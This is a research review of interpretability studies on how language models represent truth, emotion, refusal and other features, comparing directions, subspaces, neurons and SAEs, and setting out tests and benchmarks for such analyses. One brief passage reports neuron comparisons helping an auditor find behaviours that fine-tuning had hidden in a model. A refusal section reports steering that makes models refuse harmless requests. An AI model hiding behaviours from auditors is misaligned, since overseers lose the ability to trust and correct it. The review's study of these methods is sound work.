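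*Curveball Steering* (2026) uses a version of PCA that can follow curves. It reports that curved paths worked better than straight ones in several language models of up to four billion parameters, particularly where the activations were strongly curved. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) found curved paths without labelled averages or a known order. Their method reached the intended answer in all four arithmetic tasks, but its paths were more natural than those of other methods only in the tasks with fewer possible answers.

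The path between two values matters when the goal is an intermediate value, such as an average of 500 with a spread of 100, or when a steering vector is too weak to reach its target and leaves the activation partway there. Someone who only wants to change Monday to Thursday can simply replace one activation with the other. The clearest successes so far involve concepts whose values have a known order and appear directly in the next token. Wurgaft and colleagues have not tested manifold steering on refusal or sycophancy, where the values have no obvious order and the effects spread over a whole response.

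## When is one direction, or one neuron, enough?

Researchers have often relied on a single direction for properties that matter to AI safety, such as whether a statement is true or whether a model refuses a request. Work since 2024 has found that truth and refusal each involve more than one direction, but the extra directions help with some tasks and make almost no difference to others. In October and November 2026, several researchers also argued for returning to the individual neuron, a unit that much of the field had given up on.

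### Truth and negation

A truth probe separates true statements such as "Paris is in France" from false ones such as "Paris is in Italy". In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. They explained this by proposing that truth occupies a plane, in which true statements are always on the same side along one direction, but true and false statements swap sides along another when they contain "not". *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) takes the probes' failure on negated statements as its starting point.

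In a simplified version, each statement has two coordinates of 1 or −1.

| Statement | Truth | Truth without the "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Italy | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Italy | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 |

The two coordinates are equal in each affirmative statement, so the difference between the true and the false one points along (1, 1). A probe along this direction can't separate the negated statements, because both score zero. If the second coordinate is twice as large as the first, the probe points along (1, 2) and gets both negated statements wrong. The true one, at (1, −2), scores −3, and the false one, at (−1, 2), scores 3. Training on all four statements solves the problem, because the second coordinate averages to zero among the true statements and among the false ones, leaving only the first.

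*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a reversal of this kind. Probes trained on simple affirmative facts were almost perfect on such facts from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 they ranked nearly all false negated statements above the true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same facts worked well on negated statements too. Based on the simplified version, the reversal may occur because the early layers mainly represent whether Paris and France belong together, and "not" takes effect later.

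One direction can be enough to distinguish true statements from false ones if researchers choose a suitable layer and train the probe on both statements and their negations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023 with classifiers that use only the wording. Probes trained on statements about cities and their negations were 96 per cent accurate on negated statements about Spanish translations in Llama 2 13B, and 99 per cent accurate in Llama 2 70B. The wording-only classifiers were 50 per cent accurate, the same as guessing.

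Changing the comparison in a statement can also reverse a probe, as negation can. Probes trained only on statements that one number was larger than another, and tested only on statements that one was smaller, had an accuracy of 7 per cent in the 13B model and 55 per cent in the 70B model. The wording-only classifier got every test statement wrong, probably because a cue such as "a high first number means true" means the opposite in the test statements. The 13B model's probe may have learned a similar cue. A second direction would not help much unless the training data also included both comparisons.

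A single direction also works less well when the model doesn't know the facts. In small language models, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* compared one truth axis with a linear probe that could use the whole activation. The gap between them widened with the share of facts that the model could not produce. This limits the use of a truth direction for catching a model's mistakes, since many of them will concern facts it doesn't know.

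Adding more directions to a truth probe can't settle what it measures. In the simplified setting of *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), the "true" attribute of a subject is the one that appears with it most often in the training data. The model memorised these associations quickly, then more slowly learned to separate true from false statements linearly. A direction that separates the two perfectly could therefore track what people usually write, and might classify a common misconception as true.

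The plane may also be two separate features rather than a single two-dimensional one. If the four kinds of statement in the table are equally common, the coordinates are independent, and the test that Engels and colleagues proposed would split them into two features. In ordinary text, negated statements are less common, so the coordinates would usually agree and the same test might not split them.

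### Emotion

Psychologists often describe feelings by valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) identified a plane in a language model's activations that matches these two scales. When the researchers projected steering vectors for individual emotions onto the plane, the vectors formed a rough circle, an arrangement psychologists call a circumplex.

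The emotion circle looks like the weekday circle, but its axes are easier to interpret. Valence and arousal each mean something on their own, as latitude and longitude do. Valence alone distinguishes joy from sadness, whereas the first coordinate of the weekday circle has no meaning by itself. The irreducibility test could miss this difference because it doesn't take into account what the axes mean.

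The circle adds little evidence beyond the two directions. Human ratings of emotions form a similar circle, so any two directions that reproduce those ratings well will also arrange the emotions in a circle.

For a task such as detecting whether a text sounds unpleasant, the valence direction may be enough. It can't separate anger from sadness, which are both unpleasant, but arousal can. The plane formed by the two directions still loses some distinctions, such as the one between anger and fear, which are both unpleasant and high in arousal. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* therefore treats emotion labels separately from the two continuous scales. Its case for the plane is mainly practical. The structure carried over to several kinds of behaviour, which suggests that two shared directions could replace a separate direction for each task.

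### Refusal

Arditi and colleagues (2024) reported that a single direction strongly influenced whether a chat model refused a request. Their work concerned harmful requests, but models also decline requests that are incomplete, that need abilities they lack, or that treat them as human. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these refusals share a direction.

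Researchers divided prompts from four benchmarks into 11 sets, each for one type of refusal. For each set, they computed the average activation for 32 prompts that called for refusal and for 32 harmless ones, and used the difference between the two averages as the refusal direction. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety and content rules formed one cluster, and those for missing abilities or missing information formed another.

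The researchers then steered Gemma, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B along each direction in turn. They used 100 prompts that the models should refuse and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each group. Ten directions had similar effects in all three models, but the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen.

| Model | Refusals of prompts it should refuse, ten directions | Refusals of harmless prompts, ten directions | The same two figures for the "incomplete" direction |
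|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96–100% | 93–100% | 92% and 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88–100% | 85–100% | 65% and 70% |
| Qwen 7B | 93–97% | 90–100% | 50% and 47% |

Most of these figures are near 100 per cent, which leaves little room for directions to differ. When Joad and colleagues also tried weaker steering, refusals rose slightly more gradually with the directions for incomplete, ambiguous or impossible requests, but refusals of harmless prompts still rose along with refusals of other prompts.

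Directions can differ this much and still have the same effect if they share a component. Suppose each direction is the sum of two equally long vectors, one common to all the directions and one unique to it, and all these vectors are perpendicular to one another. Every pair of directions then has a cosine similarity of 0.5, and a push of 100 along any of them moves the activation about 71 along the common vector. If refusal in later layers depends mainly on the common component, a strong enough push along any of the directions will produce refusals.

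Joad and colleagues found some support for this picture using a sparse autoencoder. A small core of its dictionary elements was active in many types of refusal, and a longer list of elements was specific to one or a few types. The elements most closely tied to each type could reconstruct that type's direction, typically with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.97.

The directions did produce different styles of refusal. Steering with the direction for requests that treat the model as human led to replies stressing that the model was not a person, while the direction for incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion. Other directions led to moral judgements or professional disclaimers.

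Geometrically different directions can therefore have similar effects on how often a model refuses. One direction is enough to make these models refuse more often, but it doesn't make them better at choosing what to refuse. Accuracy over all 200 prompts stayed between 47.5 and 53.5 per cent with every direction, compared with 50 per cent before steering. Controlling the wording of refusals, or explaining why a model declined, requires understanding the differences between directions. Other experiments in the same paper indicate that the safety direction does not account for every type of refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues reported in 2025 that refusal can involve several independent directions that together form a cone.

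### The case for neurons

Neurons are the hidden units inside a transformer's MLP blocks. In most recent language models, a neuron adds this vector to the residual stream:

SiLU(g · x) × (u · x) × w

Here x is the activation that enters the block, and g, u and w are the neuron's fixed vectors. SiLU is close to zero for very negative numbers and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged, so the reading along g works as a gate. The reading along u helps set the size and sign of the output. The neuron can only add or subtract some amount of w, so its output always lies along one direction.

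Researchers moved away from studying single neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated inputs. One well-known neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers usually attributed this to superposition, so they trained SAEs and studied the dictionary elements instead. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that this was mostly a mistake. He worked on some of the early evidence for superposition in image models and now thinks he misread it.

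Cammarata's alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron picks up related meanings as it develops. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The final set of meanings looks arbitrary to someone who hasn't seen how it developed. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimated that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

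Those percentages depend on what counts as one job and on which activations are considered weak enough to ignore. One neuron, for example, activates strongly for the Titanic and more weakly for other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata warns against relying heavily on the exact figures.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations to zero for each token, the model's loss (average prediction error) rose by 2.9 per cent. If the loss had been 2 in the usual units, this rise would lower the typical probability of the correct next token by about 6 per cent of its value. Such a small average change could still hide a larger drop in performance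 on rare skills.

They also examined what activates each neuron and which later parts of the network use its output, then grouped the neuron's activations by these connections instead of by topic. Most neurons had one group, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. With a description, another model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text will usually be about something else. A harder test used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulation repaired 73 per cent of the damage from switching the neuron off that the test allowed it to repair.

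*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons must stay active for each token in 23 open models to hold the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the necessary share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 neurons to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. Nobody can explain a prediction by reading 286,000 neuron descriptions, even if each one is clear.

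inneratom-ai also question how typical the model in the original test is. Goodfire's 7.8 per cent leaves out an additional expert that processes every token. When they counted it, the share kept under the same rule was about 18 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective partly because the network had already sorted the tokens before they reached an expert.

The number of neurons that matter for one behaviour can be much smaller. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for analysing a behaviour as SAE elements. They use gradients to trace which neurons cause a particular output, so they don't need to train a separate dictionary.

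### What the one per cent measures

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B is active in two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both, it adds the token "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs didn't mention the name.

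They interpreted outputs like this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic had introduced earlier in 2026. The method averages many Jacobians between layers to get a linear map from a vector in the middle of the network to the concepts that vector represents. Some of these Jacobians are very noisy, and Anthropic has since published a version that filters them.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a share of cases, not of neurons, so more than 1 per cent of neurons could have several meanings. The figure also doesn't measure how many neurons help to represent each concept. They found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so one can often see what each contributes even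 though none represents the fact alone.

They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This makes it easier to add up contributions from different layers, since an output that means "John" in layer 20 would mean much the same in layer 28.

### Are features still spread over many neurons?

Readable neurons and multi-dimensional features can be two descriptions of the same network. For example, seven neurons could each be active for one weekday and add that day's position on the circle. Each neuron would be readable on its own, but the order of the days would lie in the angles between the neurons' output vectors. Similarly, each of Llama's 28 addition neurons has a fairly clear role, but the total lies in the angle of their combined output. The J-lens may also be less informative about such neurons, since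 no word stands for a wave with a period of five.

Linsefors (2026) proposes a similar division in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, but not in the neurons of well-trained models that are near their full capacity. The residual stream has fewer dimensions and more to store, so it needs more compression. She argues that superposition in the neurons as well would create too much interference. If she is right, each neuron could have a clear role while the features that neurons write share the residual stream's limited space.

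A neuron that responds to several concepts also doesn't prove superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that features can be perpendicular to each other without lining up with the neurons. For example, two perpendicular features could lie at 45 degrees to two neurons. One neuron would then respond equally to both features, even though there are no more features than neurons. Rotating the axes would separate the two features completely.

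Researchers still disagree about computation. Heimersheim, a co-author of *Spokes, not a Ring*, accepts that researchers may have misread many neurons as having several meanings. But he thinks language models perform more independent computations, including looking up facts, than they have neurons. That would be impossible if each neuron worked on only one thing, so he expects many computations to be spread across shared neurons. He also worries that the texts that activate a neuron most strongly give a plausible but incomplete account of it.

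Some of Cammarata's evidence against superposition comes from retraining a layer with as few as ten neurons. Heimersheim finds this unconvincing because superposition works well only with many dimensions or neurons, so one would expect it to be absent from such a small layer anyway. A better test would replace many neurons at once with simulations based on their descriptions, since small errors in thousands of descriptions could add up. The 73 per cent that Tigges and colleagues report concerns the damage from switching off a single neuron.

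Neurons are also only part of the network. For example, a complete list of neuron descriptions would miss most of the mechanism Claude uses to count characters, because attention heads do most of the counting.

### Matching the description to the task

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they output, without training on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on such examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. A team without labels could therefore start with neurons and accept some loss in detection, though a trained classifier would probably be better if good labels are available.

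Neurons also make it easier to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Each neuron keeps its place in the network, so researchers can compare the two versions neuron by neuron, whereas SAEs trained separately on each version might divide the same feature differently. Shone and Dunlap report that comparing neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in a model.

A single direction or neuron is a reasonable choice when the goal is one score or one change in behaviour, such as detecting familiar false statements or making a model refuse more often. Researchers can then measure how much performance they lose by testing a probe or intervention that uses more dimensions on the same task. The comparison should include cases where the two methods are most likely to give different results, such as negated statements when testing truth detection and harmless requests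 when testing refusal.

Reducing a feature to one direction may lose little on one task but more on another. One direction was enough to read Claude's character count, but the model detects the end of a line by rotating one curve against another, which requires more than one direction.

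## What must a joint analysis show before it is trusted?

Analyzing several directions at once gives researchers more freedom than analyzing one. They choose how many directions to use, which axes to plot and what shape to fit, and any of these choices can produce a convincing result by accident. The table lists nine requirements, with a test for each.

| Requirement | Test | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
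| The result doesn't depend on the axes inside the subspace | Rotate the axes at random and repeat the analysis | Giving a meaning to one component when its angle is arbitrary |
| The subspace does better than the best single direction and other subspaces of equal dimension | Compare held-out scores with those of one direction, random subspaces and the top principal components | Mistaking the benefit of extra dimensions for a discovery |
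| The result holds for new prompts and new values | Hold out whole prompt templates and whole values, such as every sentence about Thursday | Mistaking a fit to the examples for general structure |
| The structure exceeds a suitable null | Repeat the analysis on data that lack the claimed structure but are otherwise similar | Interpreting waves or arches that PCA finds in any smooth data |
| The subspace affects the intended variable and leaves others alone | Patch it and check both the answers that should change and those that should not | Mistaking readable information for information the model uses, or general disruption for control |
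| Interventions stay within the natural range | Compare the altered activations with natural ones | Success through a normally dormant pathway |
| Intermediate points have intermediate meanings, if the claim is that the feature is continuous | Intervene between known values, in early layers as well as late ones | Drawing a continuous curve through separate states |
| The subspace is stable across samples, seeds and, for general claims, models | Fit it again and measure the angle between the results | Reporting an accident of one sample or one training run |
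| The method recovers known structure | Run it on synthetic data with and without a planted feature | Trusting a method that misses real features or finds absent ones |

Testing on held-out data, comparing with baselines and patching are established practice. Individual papers have argued for most of the other checks, but the full list is a synthesis, not a published standard. A survey by Barez and colleagues describes the field's standards as still evolving and proposes its own evaluation framework with five dimensions.

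### Why the dimensions have to match

A larger subspace captures more of any direction, even an unrelated one. Suppose we randomly divide a 100-dimensional activation space into ten perpendicular subspaces of ten dimensions each. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared lengths of a direction's parts in the ten subspaces add up to its own squared length. Because the division is random, each subspace holds a tenth of that squared length on average. In general, a random subspace of k dimensions out of d holds k/d of it on average.

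A ten-dimensional subspace that holds 12 per cent of a direction's squared length is unremarkable, since random ten-dimensional subspaces average 10 per cent with a standard deviation of about 4 points. The same share would be striking for a single direction, because random directions average 1 per cent and fewer than one in 2,000 would reach 12.

Random subspaces are often too easy to beat as controls. The study of language subspaces by Punglia and colleagues showed that the top principal components are a harder comparison. Controls can also be matched on some other property. For example, *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) uses random control subspaces with matched principal angles, which measure how closely two subspaces align.

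The same principle applies to groups of SAE elements. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed nine elements that were active throughout a task in which Gemma 2 2B had to find trigger words and give the matching label. Accuracy on questions the model had answered correctly fell from 100 to 18.4 per cent. When they instead removed nine other elements that were active with similar frequency and strength, and repeated this 20 times, accuracy averaged 93.6 per cent, so the large drop depended on which elements were removed.

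### New data and planted answers

Held-out data matter most when researchers have tried many subspaces and layers. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tested whether language models use their representation of a cue in the prompt. Removing that representation had an effect of 0.0018 (interval 0.0003 to 0.0035) on the data used for selection, but −0.0006 on the test data, with an interval that included zero.

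Replacing the cue's representation gave a more stable result. In one model, the replacement had a larger effect than two controls with all three random seeds, though the difference was below 0.0005. One control used shuffled labels and the other matched the covariance of the data. But the real replacements and the controls changed the activations by different amounts, which could explain the larger effect. A control should match the size of the change as well as the number of dimensions.

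A further test is whether the analysis holds for new combinations of familiar values. Zeng and Wang measured whether a classifier for one variable, such as the current rule of a game, still worked when the other variables took combinations left out of its training. A classifier that learns each combination separately can pass an ordinary held-out test but fails on new combinations. They also checked whether the direction for that variable stayed parallel across conditions.

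Synthetic data can show how often a method is wrong. A small model trained on an artificial language isn't enough for this, because it may not represent the language as its designers expect. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) avoids this problem by constructing the representations directly. In nearly every setting, its measure found an effect in under 10 per cent of the runs where the true effect was zero. The highest rate was 14 per cent, in the narrowest representations.

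Planted features also make negative results more informative. *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (2026) planted three kinds of signal: one that affected the output, one that was equally readable but unused, and one with no relevant content. The method classified all three correctly with each of three random seeds. It accepted none of the geometric structures it tested in the models under study. The planted signals show that the search could succeed, but they all had forms the method could search for, so it could still miss features of other forms.

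### What RAVEL and MIB measure

RAVEL, which Jing Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without disturbing the rest. For example, researchers replace part of the activation for Paris with the same part of the activation for Tokyo. If that part contains only the country, the model should output Japan as the country Paris is in but still output French as its language.

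*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes RAVEL's questions about cities. Half the questions ask about the attribute that should change and half about one that should not. Replacing the whole activation changes every attribute, so it scores only about 50 per cent. Other tasks include multiple-choice science questions from the ARC dataset, where the variable is the position of the right answer.

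The table gives the scores for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers. Each score is the percentage of patches that produced the expected answer.

| What they patched | Continent | Country | Language | Position of the answer (ARC, easy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 75 | 58 | 63 | 74 |
| Selected raw coordinates | 68 | 53 | 58 | 69 |
| Selected principal components | 62 | 48 | 53 | 72 |
| Selected SAE elements | 64 | 50 | 55 | 55 |
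| Whole activation | 53 | 47 | 47 | 47 |

For the three middle rows, Mueller and colleagues used labelled examples to learn which coordinates, components or elements to patch. DAS was the only method that also used labels to learn the directions.

PCA beat SAEs by 8 to 17 points on the ARC questions across Llama and Gemma 2 2B. On RAVEL, it trailed SAEs by 1 to 3 points, raw coordinates by 3 to 6, and DAS by 10 to 13. PCA also did badly at locating the answer itself in a simpler multiple-choice task with only about 100 training examples, which Mueller and colleagues suspect were too few to calculate good components. PCA is a serious baseline for SAEs, but the directions along which activations vary most don't always isolate a variable.

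No method clearly found a variable for carrying the one in two-digit addition. DAS averaged 54 per cent in Llama, and every method was at chance in Gemma. The models may have no such variable, which would fit the evidence that Llama adds on circles, a method that doesn't need a separate carry.

Newer methods have raised the scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which one team added non-linear steps to the training of DAS. In Llama, the team's simpler version scored 84, 70 and 72 on continent, country and language, while ordinary DAS scored 75, 58 and 63, but it did not improve on DAS for the carry. In 2026, Shafran and colleagues' mixture of factor analysers beat PCA and SAEs on RAVEL by 3 to 16 points.

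Arad and colleagues caution that a flexible method may learn the variable on its own instead of finding it in the model, and they call for more controls. A high score on this benchmark meets the requirement for a causal effect. On RAVEL, it also meets the requirement to leave other variables unchanged. It doesn't show that the altered activations are natural or that the variable has a particular shape.

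### What AxBench measures

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) applies a more practical test, measuring how well a method can detect a concept in text or make a model write about it. It uses 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. The supervised methods get 144 examples per concept, half of which contain it. The detection test includes difficult cases in which a related word appears in a different sense.

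For steering, a language model gives each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0. This prevents a method from scoring well by producing nonsense that includes the concept.

Prompting was best at steering, followed by fine-tuning. Simple supervised methods, such as the difference between two averages, were best at detection, and SAEs were not competitive on either test. PCA was at a disadvantage because it used only the examples that contained the concept. For example, the direction along which texts about the Golden Gate Bridge vary most might separate poems from travel guides, whereas the difference between averages is designed to separate texts about the bridge from other texts.

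*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argues that AxBench was unfair to SAEs because of how researchers had labelled the elements. Jørgensen and Hansen matched elements to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept those that also influenced the output. With these labels, SAEs steered Gemma 2 nearly as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, but still less well as prompting. A low score can therefore come from choosing the wrong elements even when the dictionary contains useful ones. However, Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a separate steering strength for each element, so better labels may not explain the whole improvement.

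All the interpretability methods in AxBench use one direction per concept, so the benchmark can't show whether a joint analysis would do better. MAxBench, the later comparison by Appapogu and colleagues, fills part of this gap by including subspaces and curves.

### Evidence gates before a geometric label

In July 2026, Hoang and colleagues proposed thresholds, called evidence gates, that data must pass before researchers describe the data's shape. They applied the gates to the effects of SAE elements on the output. They removed the same element in up to 64 contexts, recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed, and scaled each change to length 1. If an element always has the same effect, the changes point in one direction. Otherwise, they may spread over a plane or a larger subspace, or form no clear shape.

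The first gates check that there is enough evidence. An element gets no geometric label if it has fewer than eight usable contexts or if its effect is close to zero in more than 30 per cent of them. Further gates test for each shape. The next table shows the gates for a plane applied to two examples from the paper. The leading directions hold shares of 0.91, 0.08 and 0.01 of the total in the first example, and 0.50, 0.45, 0.03 and 0.02 in the second.

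| Gate for a plane | Threshold | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share held by the top two directions | At least 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Share held by the second direction | At least 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Third share divided by the second | At most 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Effective number of directions, 1/Σp² | At least 1.60 | 1.20 | 2.20 |

Two directions capture 99 per cent of the first example, but nearly all of it lies along one of them, so it fails the last gate and cannot be said to fill a plane. The second example passes every gate.

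If at least 32 contexts are available, Hoang and colleagues also refit the subspace on 20 random subsets, each with three-quarters of the contexts. For a plane, the largest angle between the original and the new fit should be 30 degrees or less in about 90 per cent of the subsets. If the subspace fails this test, they mark its label as unstable but keep it.

The gates ruled out most claims. Across three SAEs, 19,382 elements were linked to the country of a city, but 8,750 of them had too little evidence for a label. Of the other 10,632, only 25 had one consistent direction of effect, about 19 per cent had some other low-dimensional pattern, and most of the rest were diffuse or fitted no category.

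These figures describe one layer of one model, and they measure changes in the output, which can be complicated even if the activation changes along a single line. Hoang and colleagues call their thresholds "reporting gates rather than universal constants". A feature that passes the thresholds for a plane could still be either a circle or a filled disc. The general approach would still transfer well to activations, because researchers would have to state in advance what counts as too little evidence.

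### Geometric stability

Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, first published in January, proposes a different kind of check. It splits the coordinates of an activation at random into two halves, A and B, and calculates the distances between all pairs of inputs within each half. The score is

S = average of ρ(D_A, D_B) over many random splits

where D_A and D_B are the two lists of distances and ρ is their rank correlation. A score near 1 means that either half of the coordinates gives almost the same geometry.

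A stable geometry is not necessarily useful. Among 170 vision models, DINOv2 was one of the best at transferring to new tasks but was in the bottom quarter for stability on five of six image collections. The stability score may indicate how much a result depends on the choice of coordinates. Raju trained linear probes on random halves of the coordinates and measured how much their accuracy varied. After adjusting for how well each model suited the task, Raju found that accuracy varied less for more stable models on five of the six collections.

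The score depends on the choice of axes. If a network stored the weekday circle in just two of its 768 coordinates, a random split would separate them about half the time, and then neither half would contain the circle. After a rotation that spread the same circle evenly over all 768, each half would show it almost perfectly. In a real test, Raju rotated one representation to its principal axes, and the score fell from 0.903 to nearly zero, although all the distances between inputs stayed the same.

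Geometric stability therefore conflicts with the requirement that results not depend on the axes. Testing for it makes sense for neurons, because the network's design singles out their axes, and for any analysis that uses only some of the coordinates. In the residual stream, individual coordinates need not mean anything, so a low stability score is no reason to doubt a subspace. A better test there is to refit the subspace on new samples and measure the angle between the old and new fits.

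### Requirements that conflict

Isolating a variable can require an activation that no real input would produce. In the RAVEL example, a successful patch makes the model treat Paris as a French-speaking city in Japan, and also in Europe if the patch leaves the continent unchanged. Mueller and colleagues favour patching because it sets components to values they would actually take. The part taken from Tokyo does have such a value, but combining it with the rest of the Paris activation may still produce something unnatural.

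Choosing the pairs carefully reduces the conflict. Vienna and Berlin are both German-speaking European cities, for example, so changing Vienna's country to Berlin's produces an ordinary combination for a model to represent. Researchers could report results for such pairs separately from those for impossible combinations. If a patch works only on the impossible combinations, a dormant pathway becomes a more likely explanation.

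Tests of continuity have a similar problem. If natural text produces no activations in the gaps between the weekdays, moving an activation into a gap takes it outside its natural range. An odd response could then mean that the days are separate states, or only that the model has never processed such an activation.
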